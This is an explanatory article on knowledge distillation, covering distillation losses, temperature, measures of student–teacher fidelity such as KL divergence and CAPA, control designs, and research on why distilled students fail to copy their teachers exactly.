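# How faithfully distilled neural networks copy their teachers

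## Knowledge distillation and the idea of a faithful copy

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to make models smaller. A very large network, or an ensemble (several networks whose predictions are averaged), tends to be accurate but slow and expensive to run. A small student trained on its outputs is often more accurate than the same network would be after ordinary training. Developers of language models now use distillation for this purpose and for others, such as merging several specialist models into one.

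*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments that contradict a good part of what it calls the conventional narrative, in which the student receives the teacher's knowledge more or less intact. The word "distillation" suggests the same thing. The discrepancy hardly matters for many practical purposes, because a student that scores well is useful however it learned to do so, but it does matter to anyone who wants to substitute the student for the teacher.

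### Classifiers, logits and soft labels

A classifier is a network that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its last layer produces one number for each class, called a logit, and a higher logit means stronger support for that class. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1.

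Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, in many small steps to lower a score called the loss. In ordinary training, the loss is the cross-entropy with the true label, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is 0.02 when that probability is 0.98, and 0.69 when it is 0.5.

A true label records only which class is right. A trained network also assigns probabilities to the wrong classes, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) that the ratios among these probabilities show how the network tends to generalize. In their example, a good classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. They argued that a student network should learn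 from these ratios. The teacher's full probability distribution, used as a training target, is called a soft label.

A confident teacher might give one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s, but they are so close to zero that they barely affect the loss.

### The distillation loss

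Hinton and colleagues' remedy was the temperature, *T*, a number that divides every logit before softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class *i* and pᵢ its probability. At T = 1 this is ordinary softmax, and higher values flatten the distribution. Teacher and student both use the raised temperature during distillation, and the student goes back to T = 1 afterwards. The full loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

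L = α · CE(true label, student at T = 1) + (1 − α) · T² · CE(teacher at T, student at T)

where CE(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, and α, at least 0 and less than 1, sets the weight on the true labels. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the teacher. The factor T² is bookkeeping. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients of the teacher term (the rates of change that set the size of each training step) roughly in proportion to 1/T², and the factor restores the balance.

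Suppose a teacher network classifies an image of a BMW into one of three classes. A half-trained student gives the correct class the same probability as the teacher does, but ranks the two wrong classes in the opposite order.

| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
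| Student's logits | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

Both networks have a loss of 0.018 on the true label, so only the teacher term distinguishes them, and its strength depends on the temperature. At T = 1, the term's gradient on the student's garbage-truck logit has a size of 0.018. At T = 4, with the T² factor included, the size is 0.62, about 35 times as large. The true-label term pushes that logit very slightly away from the teacher's value.

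The example also shows why a perfect copy does not have a loss of zero. At T = 4, the cross-entropy between teacher and student is 0.987 (before the T² factor). A student identical to the teacher would still have a cross-entropy of 0.832, which is the entropy of the teacher's own distribution. The remaining 0.155 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Since the teacher does not change during training, any reduction in cross-entropy reduces the KL divergence by the same amount.

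What counts as a match depends on the temperature. Hinton and colleagues showed that at very high temperatures the teacher term becomes equivalent to a squared difference between the two networks' logits, provided each set is first centered on zero. At lower temperatures, logits far below the average count for much less. That could help, since ordinary training hardly constrains those logits and they may be mostly noise, or it could discard information. In their tests on handwritten digits, students with 300 or more units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8, while a student with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. A student too small to learn everything apparently gains from ignoring part of the teacher's output.

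The weight α on the label term matters more for the idea of a copy. When α is above zero, a student that reproduced the teacher exactly would not have the lowest loss on an image the teacher gets wrong, because the label term favors the right answer. Hinton and colleagues saw this as an advantage. They wrote that a small model typically cannot match the soft labels exactly, and that it helps if its errors lean toward the right answer. Stanton and colleagues set α to zero in their main experiments because they wanted to know how well the copying itself works.

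### From model compression to language models

Knowledge distillation predates its name. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Leo Breiman and Nong Shang, who in 1996 trained single decision trees to match predictors made of many trees. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil applied it to neural networks and called it model compression. They trained a single small network on the scores that a large ensemble gave to unlabeled data. Some of their networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensemble and were often just as accurate.

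Caruana returned to the subject in 2014 with Jimmy Ba in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, in which they trained networks with a single hidden layer to recognise speech sounds. A network with 8,000 hidden units had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on the original labels and 21.6% when trained to mimic an ensemble of nine deeper networks. The ensemble's error rate was 18.5%. Even a student with 400,000 hidden units only got down to 20.0%, and Ba and Caruana attributed the remaining gap to a lack of unlabeled data. There were already two views of what a student should copy. Ba and Caruana had their students match the teacher's logits directly, without softmax, partly because softmax gives identical probabilities for the logits (10, 20, 30) and (−10, 0, 10), and they thought the difference revealed something about the teacher.

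*Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis, credits the term "knowledge distillation" to Hinton and colleagues' 2015 paper and describes their method as similar in principle to Buciluă's. The paper's best-known result is on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, while a smaller one made 146 after ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted a single number, the student's built-in bias for or against answering "3", it classified 98.6% of the test set's 3s correctly. They tuned the bias on the test set, which inflates the figure, but the student must have learned most of what it knew about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

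A language model is also a classifier. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the next one, and the loss above applies at each position. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a variant that has spread quickly. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token, even after the student makes a mistake. A student trained only on fixed answers gets no guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes, such as a wrong step in a mathematical solution. Another method, which takes less computation, trains the student on text the teacher has written, without using the teacher's probabilities.

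*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled more than ten of them into one student. They minimise the reverse KL divergence, from student to teacher, which penalises the student mainly for giving probability to tokens to which the teacher assigns little. They also compare the complete distributions over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, whereas earlier work usually scored only the token the student produced. They write that this "ensures faithful distillation of the teachers' knowledge". They say the complete comparison gives steadier gradients, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it does not guarantee that the student will match the teachers' distributions. Song and Zheng caution that merging good specialists does not automatically yield a student with all their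 strengths. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among other models that combine specialists by distillation.

Leading laboratories now regularly distill their own models into smaller and cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In the same post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude for training. According to a commentary by the legal research group LawAI, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly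 sophisticated use of American models' output. These developers want a capable student, and few have any reason to care whether it is an exact copy.

### A student that beats its teacher

Compression is no longer the only reason to use distillation, even for small networks. In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher, and *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (2021) defines the aim as better predictions. Furlanello and colleagues trained a teacher, then trained a second network of the same design, starting from different random weights, to predict the correct labels and match the teacher's outputs. The students made fewer errors than their teachers on image and language tasks. With image classifiers, the researchers repeated the step, using each student to teach the next, and found smaller gains each time.

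This is strange if distillation makes copies. As Ba and Caruana noted, a perfect copy makes the same predictions and the same mistakes as the original, so its accuracy is the same. Suppose a teacher classifies 80 of 100 new images correctly and its student 82. They must disagree on at least two images, but they could disagree on as many as 38 if they made no mistakes on the same images. We can't tell how often they disagree from the two scores alone, just as we can't tell from the 74 and 67 errors on MNIST how many of the teacher's mistakes the student shared.

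Stanton and colleagues gave two quantities in distillation the names now in use, fidelity and generalization. Fidelity is how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. Generalization is how well a network predicts the true answers on new data. Most earlier work on distillation aimed to improve generalization without distinguishing it from fidelity.

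Training on the true labels is probably not the only reason Furlanello's students beat their teachers. Stanton and colleagues set α to zero, which removes the true labels from the student's training, and distilled a mid-sized image classifier, ResNet-56, into an identical network. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and the student still beat its teacher on test images. When they added artificial images to the distillation data (the inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher), the student agreed with its teacher more often but became less accurate. When the teacher was an ensemble of three such networks, extra images raised agreement and also raised accuracy slightly. Copying a teacher more closely helps the student's accuracy when the teacher is much better than the student would be by itself. When the two are evenly matched, the student's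 gain can come from its departures from the teacher.

Stanton and colleagues also gave a reason to want fidelity itself, which is that engineers often hope a small model will keep a large one's robustness or well-calibrated uncertainty, so that they can safely deploy it in the large one's place. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as their designers intend, need fidelity even more. Some of their schemes, such as iterated amplification, train a fast model to imitate a slow process that people have reason to trust, then rely on the fast model. A student that scores well but makes its own mistakes would be a poor substitute, because people's reasons for trusting the slow process would not apply to it.

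## Measuring how closely a student matches its teacher

To measure how closely a student matches its teacher, an experimenter runs the same inputs through both networks, compares their outputs on each input, and averages the results. The inputs usually come from a held-out test set, because a student may match its teacher on the distillation data but not on other data. The comparison doesn't require true labels, although interpreting the result usually does.

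### Five measures

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists more than a dozen ways to compare two networks' outputs. Stanton and colleagues used top-1 agreement and average predictive KL divergence. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained more than 4,000 networks to find out what distillation transfers. Their paper, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, added Jensen–Shannon divergence, activation distance and rank disagreement.

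Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which student and teacher give the same most likely answer:

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[teacher's top answer on xᵢ = student's top answer on xᵢ]

The bracket counts as 1 when the student's and teacher's answers match and 0 when they don't. This is enough for someone who will use only the student's decision. It doesn't measure how confident either network was or how they ranked the other classes.

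Average predictive KL divergence depends on the whole distribution. On one input it is

KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

where pⱼ is the teacher's probability for class *j* and qⱼ the student's. A student pays most for giving almost no probability to an answer that the teacher thinks likely. The divergence has no upper limit, so a few inputs of this kind can dominate the average. It also changes with temperature. The BMW teacher and student from the earlier example are 0.155 apart at T = 4 and 0.071 apart at T = 1. Stanton and colleagues define the measure at T = 1, even for students that trained at T = 4.

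Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, *m*:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the same whichever network comes first, and it can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, so one bad input can't outweigh all the others. Some of the JS values that Mason-Williams and colleagues report for a set of city sounds are "inf" and "nan" (infinity and not-a-number). The formula can't produce these, so they probably come from probabilities that the computer rounded to zero.

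Activation distance is the mean Euclidean distance between the two networks' probability vectors, not between their internal activations. Large probabilities dominate it. If the teacher gives a class a probability of 0.018 and the student gives it 0.0003, this difference adds little to the distance, even though the teacher's probability is 60 times the student's.

Rank disagreement ignores the size of the probabilities. It is the share of positions that differ between two lists, one for each network, of all the classes from most to least likely. One misplaced class can shift every class after it. When there are many classes, most positions belong to classes that both networks give very low probabilities, and their order may be close to accidental. On a set of photographs in 200 classes, Mason-Williams and colleagues' students and controls all scored between 0.94 and 0.98, which leaves little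 room to tell them apart.

The table applies the five measures to single inputs. In the first column, the student swaps the BMW teacher's two least likely classes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used the other two pairs to show how top answers can mislead.

| | Runners-up swapped | Near tie | Confidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.982, 0.018, 0.0003 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.99, 0.01 |
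| Student | 0.982, 0.0003, 0.018 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.51, 0.49 |
| Same top answer | yes | no | yes |
| KL divergence | 0.071 | 0.0008 | 0.618 |
| JS divergence | 0.011 | 0.0002 | 0.188 |
| Activation distance | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.679 |
| Rank disagreement | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |

The near tie is the worst match of the three by top-1 agreement and rank disagreement, even though its student and teacher hardly differ. The student that has lost nearly all of its teacher's confidence gets a perfect score on both measures. Activation distance is almost the same for the swapped runners-up and the near tie, but KL divergence is almost 90 times larger for the swap.

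Two networks can also match a teacher's top answers about equally often over a whole test set while differing widely in how well they match its probabilities. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained two networks on photographs of house numbers and compared both with the same teacher. The first was trained in the ordinary way on the true labels, and its top answer differed from the teacher's on 4.5% of test images. The second learned mostly from targets that gave every digit the same probability, and its top answer differed on 4.6%. The first network's JS divergence from the teacher was 0.025 and the second's was 0.431, so only the first would be usable by someone who wanted the teacher's probabilities.

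A network is well calibrated if, for instance, the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) separates measures of calibration from measures of closeness because calibration compares the student's probabilities with the correct answers, not with the teacher's probabilities. A student could be a less faithful copy because it is better calibrated than its teacher.

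All five measures assume a fixed list of answers. For generated text, researchers instead compare whole responses, for example by word overlap or sentence embedding similarity, as in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025).

### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose three networks, trained separately, score 55%, 75% and 95% on a test. Stanton and colleagues point out that the 55% network can agree with the 95% network on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% network must agree with it on at least 70%. The 75% network therefore looks like the better copy because it is right more often, even though neither was distilled from the 95% network.

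The error rates limit how much the two networks can agree, as they did for the teacher with 80 correct answers and the student with 82. Disagreement can't be smaller than the difference between the two error rates or larger than their sum. With errors of 45% and 5%, agreement must be between 50% and 60%. With errors of 25% and 5%, it must be between 70% and 80%. The second pair will therefore always agree more than the first, however closely each student copies its teacher.

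Within its range, a pair's agreement depends on whether the networks fail on the same inputs. The usual yardstick is a pair whose errors are independent, meaning that one network's failure on an input says nothing about whether the other fails on it too. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the chance that both are right or both wrong is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used this formula to compare image classifiers with human observers. It gives an expected agreement of 54.5% for accuracies of 55% and 95%, and 72.5% for accuracies of 75% and 95%. But it treats any two wrong answers as a match, while top-1 agreement requires them to be the same. If there are K classes and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the second term has to be divided by K − 1. With ten classes, the figures drop to 52.5% and 71.4%. Two networks that are each 90%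 accurate would agree on 81% of inputs even if neither had learned anything from the other.

Real networks agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%. The researchers attributed the excess to shared assumptions and standard practices among the people who build such networks, though presumably some photographs are also just hard. Language models make similar errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs drawn from 71 models on four-option questions that both models got wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer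 about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed among the three wrong options.

A student's agreement with its teacher can therefore be well above the level the independence formula predicts, even if distillation contributed nothing to it. The formula gives a useful minimum for comparison, but measuring the effect of distillation requires training a control network without distillation.

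### Three controls and what each one removes

A control student is a comparison network trained without the signal from the teacher being studied. Its agreement with that teacher shows how much agreement arises without the signal, and the real student's fidelity is its agreement above that level. Control designs differ in what they change besides removing the signal.

Stanton and colleagues train a second teacher independently, distill a control student from it by the same procedure, and measure how often this control agrees with the first teacher. The control and the first teacher's own student both learn from soft labels, at the same temperature and on the same kind of data, so they differ only in their teacher. If they agree with the first teacher about equally often, they do so because they generalize well. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the controls often agreed with the first teacher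 nearly as much as the students trained to imitate it, which weakens raw agreement as evidence of copying.

This is the strictest design, and it may be too strict for some purposes. If every teacher of a given kind has the same flaw, both students may acquire it, and the subtraction will hide it. A small difference shows that the student picked up little that was specific to this teacher.

Mason-Williams and colleagues used two other controls. One is a network that starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains on the true labels, but sees the training examples in a different random order. It shows how alike two networks become just by sharing a starting point, an architecture and a training set. The distilled students also started from the teacher's initial weights, so some of their resemblance to the teacher could come from that shared start. But the control never receives soft labels.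 If soft labels make a student more accurate in general, its agreement with the teacher will rise as a result, and this control can't separate that gain from copying.

Their remaining control uses the ordinary distillation loss but replaces the teacher's soft labels with a target that gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, whatever the input. The researchers show that this amounts to label smoothing, an old technique that discourages overconfidence by training a network on slightly less than certain labels. If a student trained on these uniform targets becomes just as accurate as a distilled one, the accuracy gain is not evidence that the distilled student learned anything from the teacher.

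Training a student on uniform targets gives a weak control on some measures. Uniform targets pull the student's probabilities toward an even spread, which puts them far from a confident teacher's. On house numbers, for example, the JS divergence was 0.431. Distillation therefore beats this control almost automatically on KL divergence, JS divergence or activation distance, and beating it on top-1 agreement is more informative. The control also needs some weight on the true labels, because a network can't learn the task from uniform targets alone, so it has no counterpart in experiments like Stanton and colleagues', where the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs.

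*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses a simpler baseline, a student trained on the true labels with the same amount of data, and reports the difference between the distilled student's and the baseline's top-1 agreement with the teacher. Matching the amount of data matters in experiments that vary it, because networks trained on more examples tend to be more accurate and so agree more even without distillation.

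Training varies from run to run, so comparing one student with one control is weak evidence. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ten students per setting and used a statistical test of whether paired differences lean consistently in one direction. They counted a transfer as real only if, by this test, most of their measures improved on both controls. The test checks consistency, so even a tiny difference can pass. On the 200-class photographs, a fall in top-1 disagreement from 15.3% to 15.1% passed for one teacher, and the researchers rightly call a transfer of that size marginal.

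### Agreement when the teacher is right and when it is wrong

Top-1 agreement mixes two rates. If the teacher's accuracy is *a*, then

agreement = a · A(right) + (1 − a) · A(wrong)

where A(right) is the student's rate of agreement on inputs the teacher gets right, and A(wrong) its rate on inputs the teacher gets wrong. Take a teacher that is 90% accurate. One student agrees with it on 96% of the inputs it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. Another agrees on 92% and 76%. Both have an overall agreement of 90.4%, but the second has copied nearly twice as many of the teacher's mistakes.

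Agreement on wrong answers is stronger evidence of a link between two networks than agreement on right ones. Any competent network could match the teacher's right answers without help, but to match a wrong answer the student must choose the same one out of all the wrong answers available. Some mistakes are natural enough that many networks make them, as Kim and colleagues' 60% shows, but unusually high agreement on errors is a good sign of common origin. Two of the models in their data, a text-only Llama model and a Llama model that also handles images, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that the second model builds on the first.

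Mason-Williams and colleagues measure how often the student agrees with the teacher on the teacher's correct answers and on its errors, then subtract the corresponding rates for a control. When the gain is larger on errors, they call the transfer negative and asymmetric, a pattern they found repeatedly wherever the transfer was substantial. The comparison is useful, but the rate that starts lower has more room to grow. If the control agrees with the teacher on 96% of its correct answers and 40% of its errors, the student can gain at most 4 points on correct answers but 60 on errors. Suppose distillation raises these rates to 98% and 52%. The raw gains of 2 and 12 points look like a strong preference for errors, but distillation has closed half the gap on correct answers and only a fifth of the gap on errors. The raw gain shows how many more of the teacher's errors the student repeats, which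 is what matters for safety, while the share of the gap closed is better for judging whether training favors errors as such.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar et al., 2026) compares language models with versions of themselves whose weights are stored at lower precision, by counting the questions both versions answer correctly. The paper proves that two models with 60% accuracy may both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions, so this count adds a good deal to the accuracy scores. But it doesn't show whether the models make the same mistakes.

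### Adjusting for chance with CAPA

Controls take a lot of training, and an outsider comparing two finished models usually can't train any. The alternative is to correct for chance by formula. Geirhos and colleagues did so for errors with

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

where "observed" is the share of inputs on which both systems are right or both wrong, and "expected" is the share that independent errors would give. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap. On this scale, the average overlap of the ImageNet classifiers, 85% against an expected 62%, comes to about 0.6.

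Goel and colleagues kept the form of the equation and changed what goes into it. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), counts different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the networks' probabilities. For each input, they multiply the two networks' probabilities for each answer and add up the products. The sum is the chance that two answers drawn at random, one from each network's distribution, will be the same, and its average over all inputs is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is

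m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (K − 1)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the two networks give to the correct answer. If only the final answers are available, each counts as having a probability of 1. Then m₁ and m₂ are just the accuracies, and the observed agreement is ordinary top-1 agreement.

The table uses final answers on a ten-class task. Its first two rows use Stanton and colleagues' example and show the highest possible agreement for the 55% network and the lowest possible agreement for the 75% network.

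| Accuracies | Top-1 agreement | Expected from independent errors | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 95% | 60% | 52.5% | 0.16 |
| 75% and 95% | 70% | 71.4% | −0.05 |
| 90% and 90% | 82% | 81.1% | 0.05 |
| 60% and 60% | 82% | 37.8% | 0.71 |

Correcting for chance reverses the order of the first two pairs. The 55% network makes every mistake that the 95% network makes, while the 75% network shares none of them and agrees with the 95% network slightly less often than chance would predict. In the last two rows, the same 82% agreement is almost no evidence of similarity between two good networks but strong evidence of it between two poor ones.

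When CAPA is computed from full probabilities, even a perfect copy can score low, which makes it a weak guide to fidelity. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-question example in which two networks choose the same answer every time, each with a probability of 0.5, but swap the probabilities of the other two answers, 0.45 and 0.05. Top-1 agreement is 100%, but CAPA is −0.13. A perfect copy of either network would score only 0.13. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA approaches 1 only as both networks become certain. They defend this by arguing that two confident networks that agree should score higher than two hesitant ones.

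It can also score an overconfident student above an exact copy of the teacher. Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8, and is right 80% of the time. A perfect copy has a CAPA of 0.26 with this teacher, while a student that gives the same answers with complete certainty scores 0.49. KL divergence ranks them the other way round, since it is zero for the copy and infinite for the overconfident student. For distillation, then, the version of CAPA based on final answers is safer, with KL or JS divergence alongside it to compare the probabilities. Neither divergence corrects for chance agreement. Goel and colleagues note that they come out lower for two accurate networks, because both networks put most of their probability on the right answer, and that an adjusted version remains an open problem.

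CAPA scores also need a control student for comparison. A score of zero means independent errors, which networks trained separately on similar data rarely make. Goel and colleagues' survey of 130 language models found that the more capable ones had higher CAPA with one another, even across developers. A student's score of 0.5 with its teacher would be much stronger evidence of copying if a control student scored 0.1 than if it scored 0.45.

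A student that agrees with its teacher on 99% of 10,000 test images disagrees on 100 of them. Those 100 could be scattered at random or include every photograph of some rare kind, and the agreement rate would be the same. A high rate also doesn't guarantee agreement on inputs unlike those in the test set. Someone who needs to know whether the teacher would have made a particular decision has to run the teacher.

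## Why training stops short of the teacher's function

*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its input features, ends up with exactly its teacher's weights if the distillation data has at least as many examples as the input has features. The proof assumes that the student's weights start at zero and that training takes infinitely small steps. The loss of such a student has a single low point, so training can't settle anywhere else. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and Stanton and colleagues investigated how far they fall short of copying their teachers, and why.

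### An easy copy and a hard one

The first experiment produced a student that copied its teacher closely. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small five-layer network, trained to recognize MNIST's handwritten digits. It learned from only 200 of the 60,000 training images, because networks trained on the full set would all have scored above 99% and so agreed on nearly every image anyway. These teachers got 84% to 86% of the test images right. An identical student then learned from the teacher's outputs on all 60,000 images and up to about 700,000 more from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough of these images, the student's top answer matched the teacher's on over 99% of the test set. It must have reproduced more than nine in ten of the teacher's mistakes, and it was no more accurate than the teacher.

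The same procedure did much worse with ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. Artificial images from a GAN, a network that learns to produce images resembling a given collection, raised agreement, but even with 50,000 of them, test agreement stayed below 80%. With an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher, the best student reached 86% agreement.

| Task | Student | Single teacher | Ensemble of five |
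|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5 | over 99% | not reported |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | ResNet-56 | under 80% | 86% at best |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | LSTM | 86.5% | 90.8% |

The figures are top-1 agreement on test data, and each student has the same architecture as its teacher. The LSTM, an older type of network for processing text, agrees with its teacher on 86.5% of film reviews. This is less impressive than it looks, because a review has only two possible labels. Two networks as accurate as this teacher and student, with independent errors, would agree on 68% of the reviews. The corresponding figure for the ImageNet pair is 56%.

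Ensembles were easier to copy than single networks. Stanton and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 12 networks, and the student's agreement with its teacher kept rising with ensemble size, even though the student's accuracy stopped improving at about four networks. They suggest that ensembles are easier to copy because averaging smooths out the probabilities of unlikely classes.

### Capacity, architecture and the kind of task

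In self-distillation, a student's failure to match its teacher can't be due to its size, because the teacher has the same architecture and already computes the function. Stanton and colleagues report that doubling the depth of students trained on ensemble teachers raised test agreement by only 2 to 3 points.

Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, likewise found that larger students agreed with their teachers little more than smaller ones did. The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and students with 11 million or 21 million weights. Agreement was between 95.3% and 95.5% in every combination, although only the larger students gained measurably in accuracy. Yaşar doesn't report how often students trained only on the true labels agreed with the same teachers. Because every network was about 95% accurate, independent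 errors would give about 90.5% agreement, so these figures can't show how much of the agreement came from distillation.

Capacity matters more when the student is much smaller than its teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, distilled language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. The KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher got better, and past a certain point a better teacher produced a worse student. They reproduced the effect in a simplified mathematical model where teacher and student each build their answers from a limited stock of basic patterns. In this model, a teacher with a larger stock than its student uses some of its output for patterns the student can't represent, which leaves less for the patterns it can. This explains why a small model may be a poor copy of a large one, but not why a ResNet-56 disagrees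 with another ResNet-56 on a fifth of test images.

Stanton and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with VGG-16, an older design without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, to check whether the architecture was at fault. Test agreement with an ensemble of five didn't exceed 85%. Results on ImageNet and film reviews showed that the problem wasn't specific to CIFAR-100 or to images. Putting the true labels back into the loss mostly lowered agreement.

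### Too little data, or the wrong data

Many different functions match the teacher on a given set of images but differ from it elsewhere, so the distillation data may not contain enough information to single out the teacher's function. Stanton and colleagues call this the identifiability problem. If that is the problem, more varied data should help.

They tested this with data augmentation, which makes new training images by altering existing ones. The baseline used random flips and small shifts, the same alterations the teachers had seen. In separate runs, they added rotations, upside-down images, color changes, all three together, synthetic images, random noise, photographs of house numbers, and mixup, which blends two images in random proportions. The teacher labeled the altered images directly, so its outputs remained correct targets for copying even when the images were strange.

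With the ensemble of five as teacher, the baseline at temperature 4 reached 84.5% test agreement, and mixup at the same temperature did best, at 86%. Adding noise or images of house numbers made the student worse than the baseline on every measure. Temperature had a larger effect than any of these changes. In a side experiment with ResNet-20 networks and only part of CIFAR-100, raising the temperature from 1 to 4 increased agreement with a single teacher from 58.0% to 65.3% with no added images.

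Students may fail to match their teachers because they are distilled on the wrong images. Teachers tend to make very confident predictions on the images they trained on, so their outputs on those images may not be typical of their outputs elsewhere. Stanton and colleagues trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100's training set, then distilled students on that half, the other half, or both. Students distilled on only the other half agreed with the teacher more often on test images than students distilled on only the teacher's half, but they were less accurate. Using both halves gave the best results, but agreement still reached only about 85%.

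Stanton and colleagues concluded that a shortage of teacher labels is very unlikely to be the main obstacle, because adding labels helped less than changing the temperature did. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on images that were distorted, blended or synthetic, or on a few tens of thousands of real ones, so it doesn't show what a student would do with far more good images than the teacher had.

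### Failure on the distillation data itself

The figures so far come from test images. Stanton and colleagues then found that the student often didn't match its teacher even on the images it had trained on. When they added 50,000 synthetic images to CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 student matched a ResNet-56 teacher on 95% of the distillation data. With rotations, upside-down images or color changes, agreement fell to between 80% and 90%, and with all three combined it was 60% in self-distillation.

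Both the data and the optimization can limit how closely a student copies its teacher. With only flips and shifts as augmentation, the ResNet-56 student matched its teacher almost perfectly on the training images but still disagreed with it on a large share of the test images. The optimization succeeded, but the data didn't contain enough information to determine the teacher's function. Heavier augmentation added information about the teacher, but the student could no longer fit the data.

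The combined augmentations gave the lowest agreement in training (60%), yet higher test agreement than several gentler policies. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the training figure is for rotated, recolored and inverted images and the test figure is for ordinary ones. Stanton and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because a student needs many teacher labels to match the teacher on new images, but using images the teacher never trained on makes the matching harder.

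To study the optimization problem alone, they moved to a smaller network, ResNet-20, which failed to match a teacher of the same architecture in training even with flips and shifts. They first replaced its batch normalization layers so that identical weights would guarantee identical outputs. These layers keep running statistics of the network's internal activity, which can differ between two networks with the same weights.

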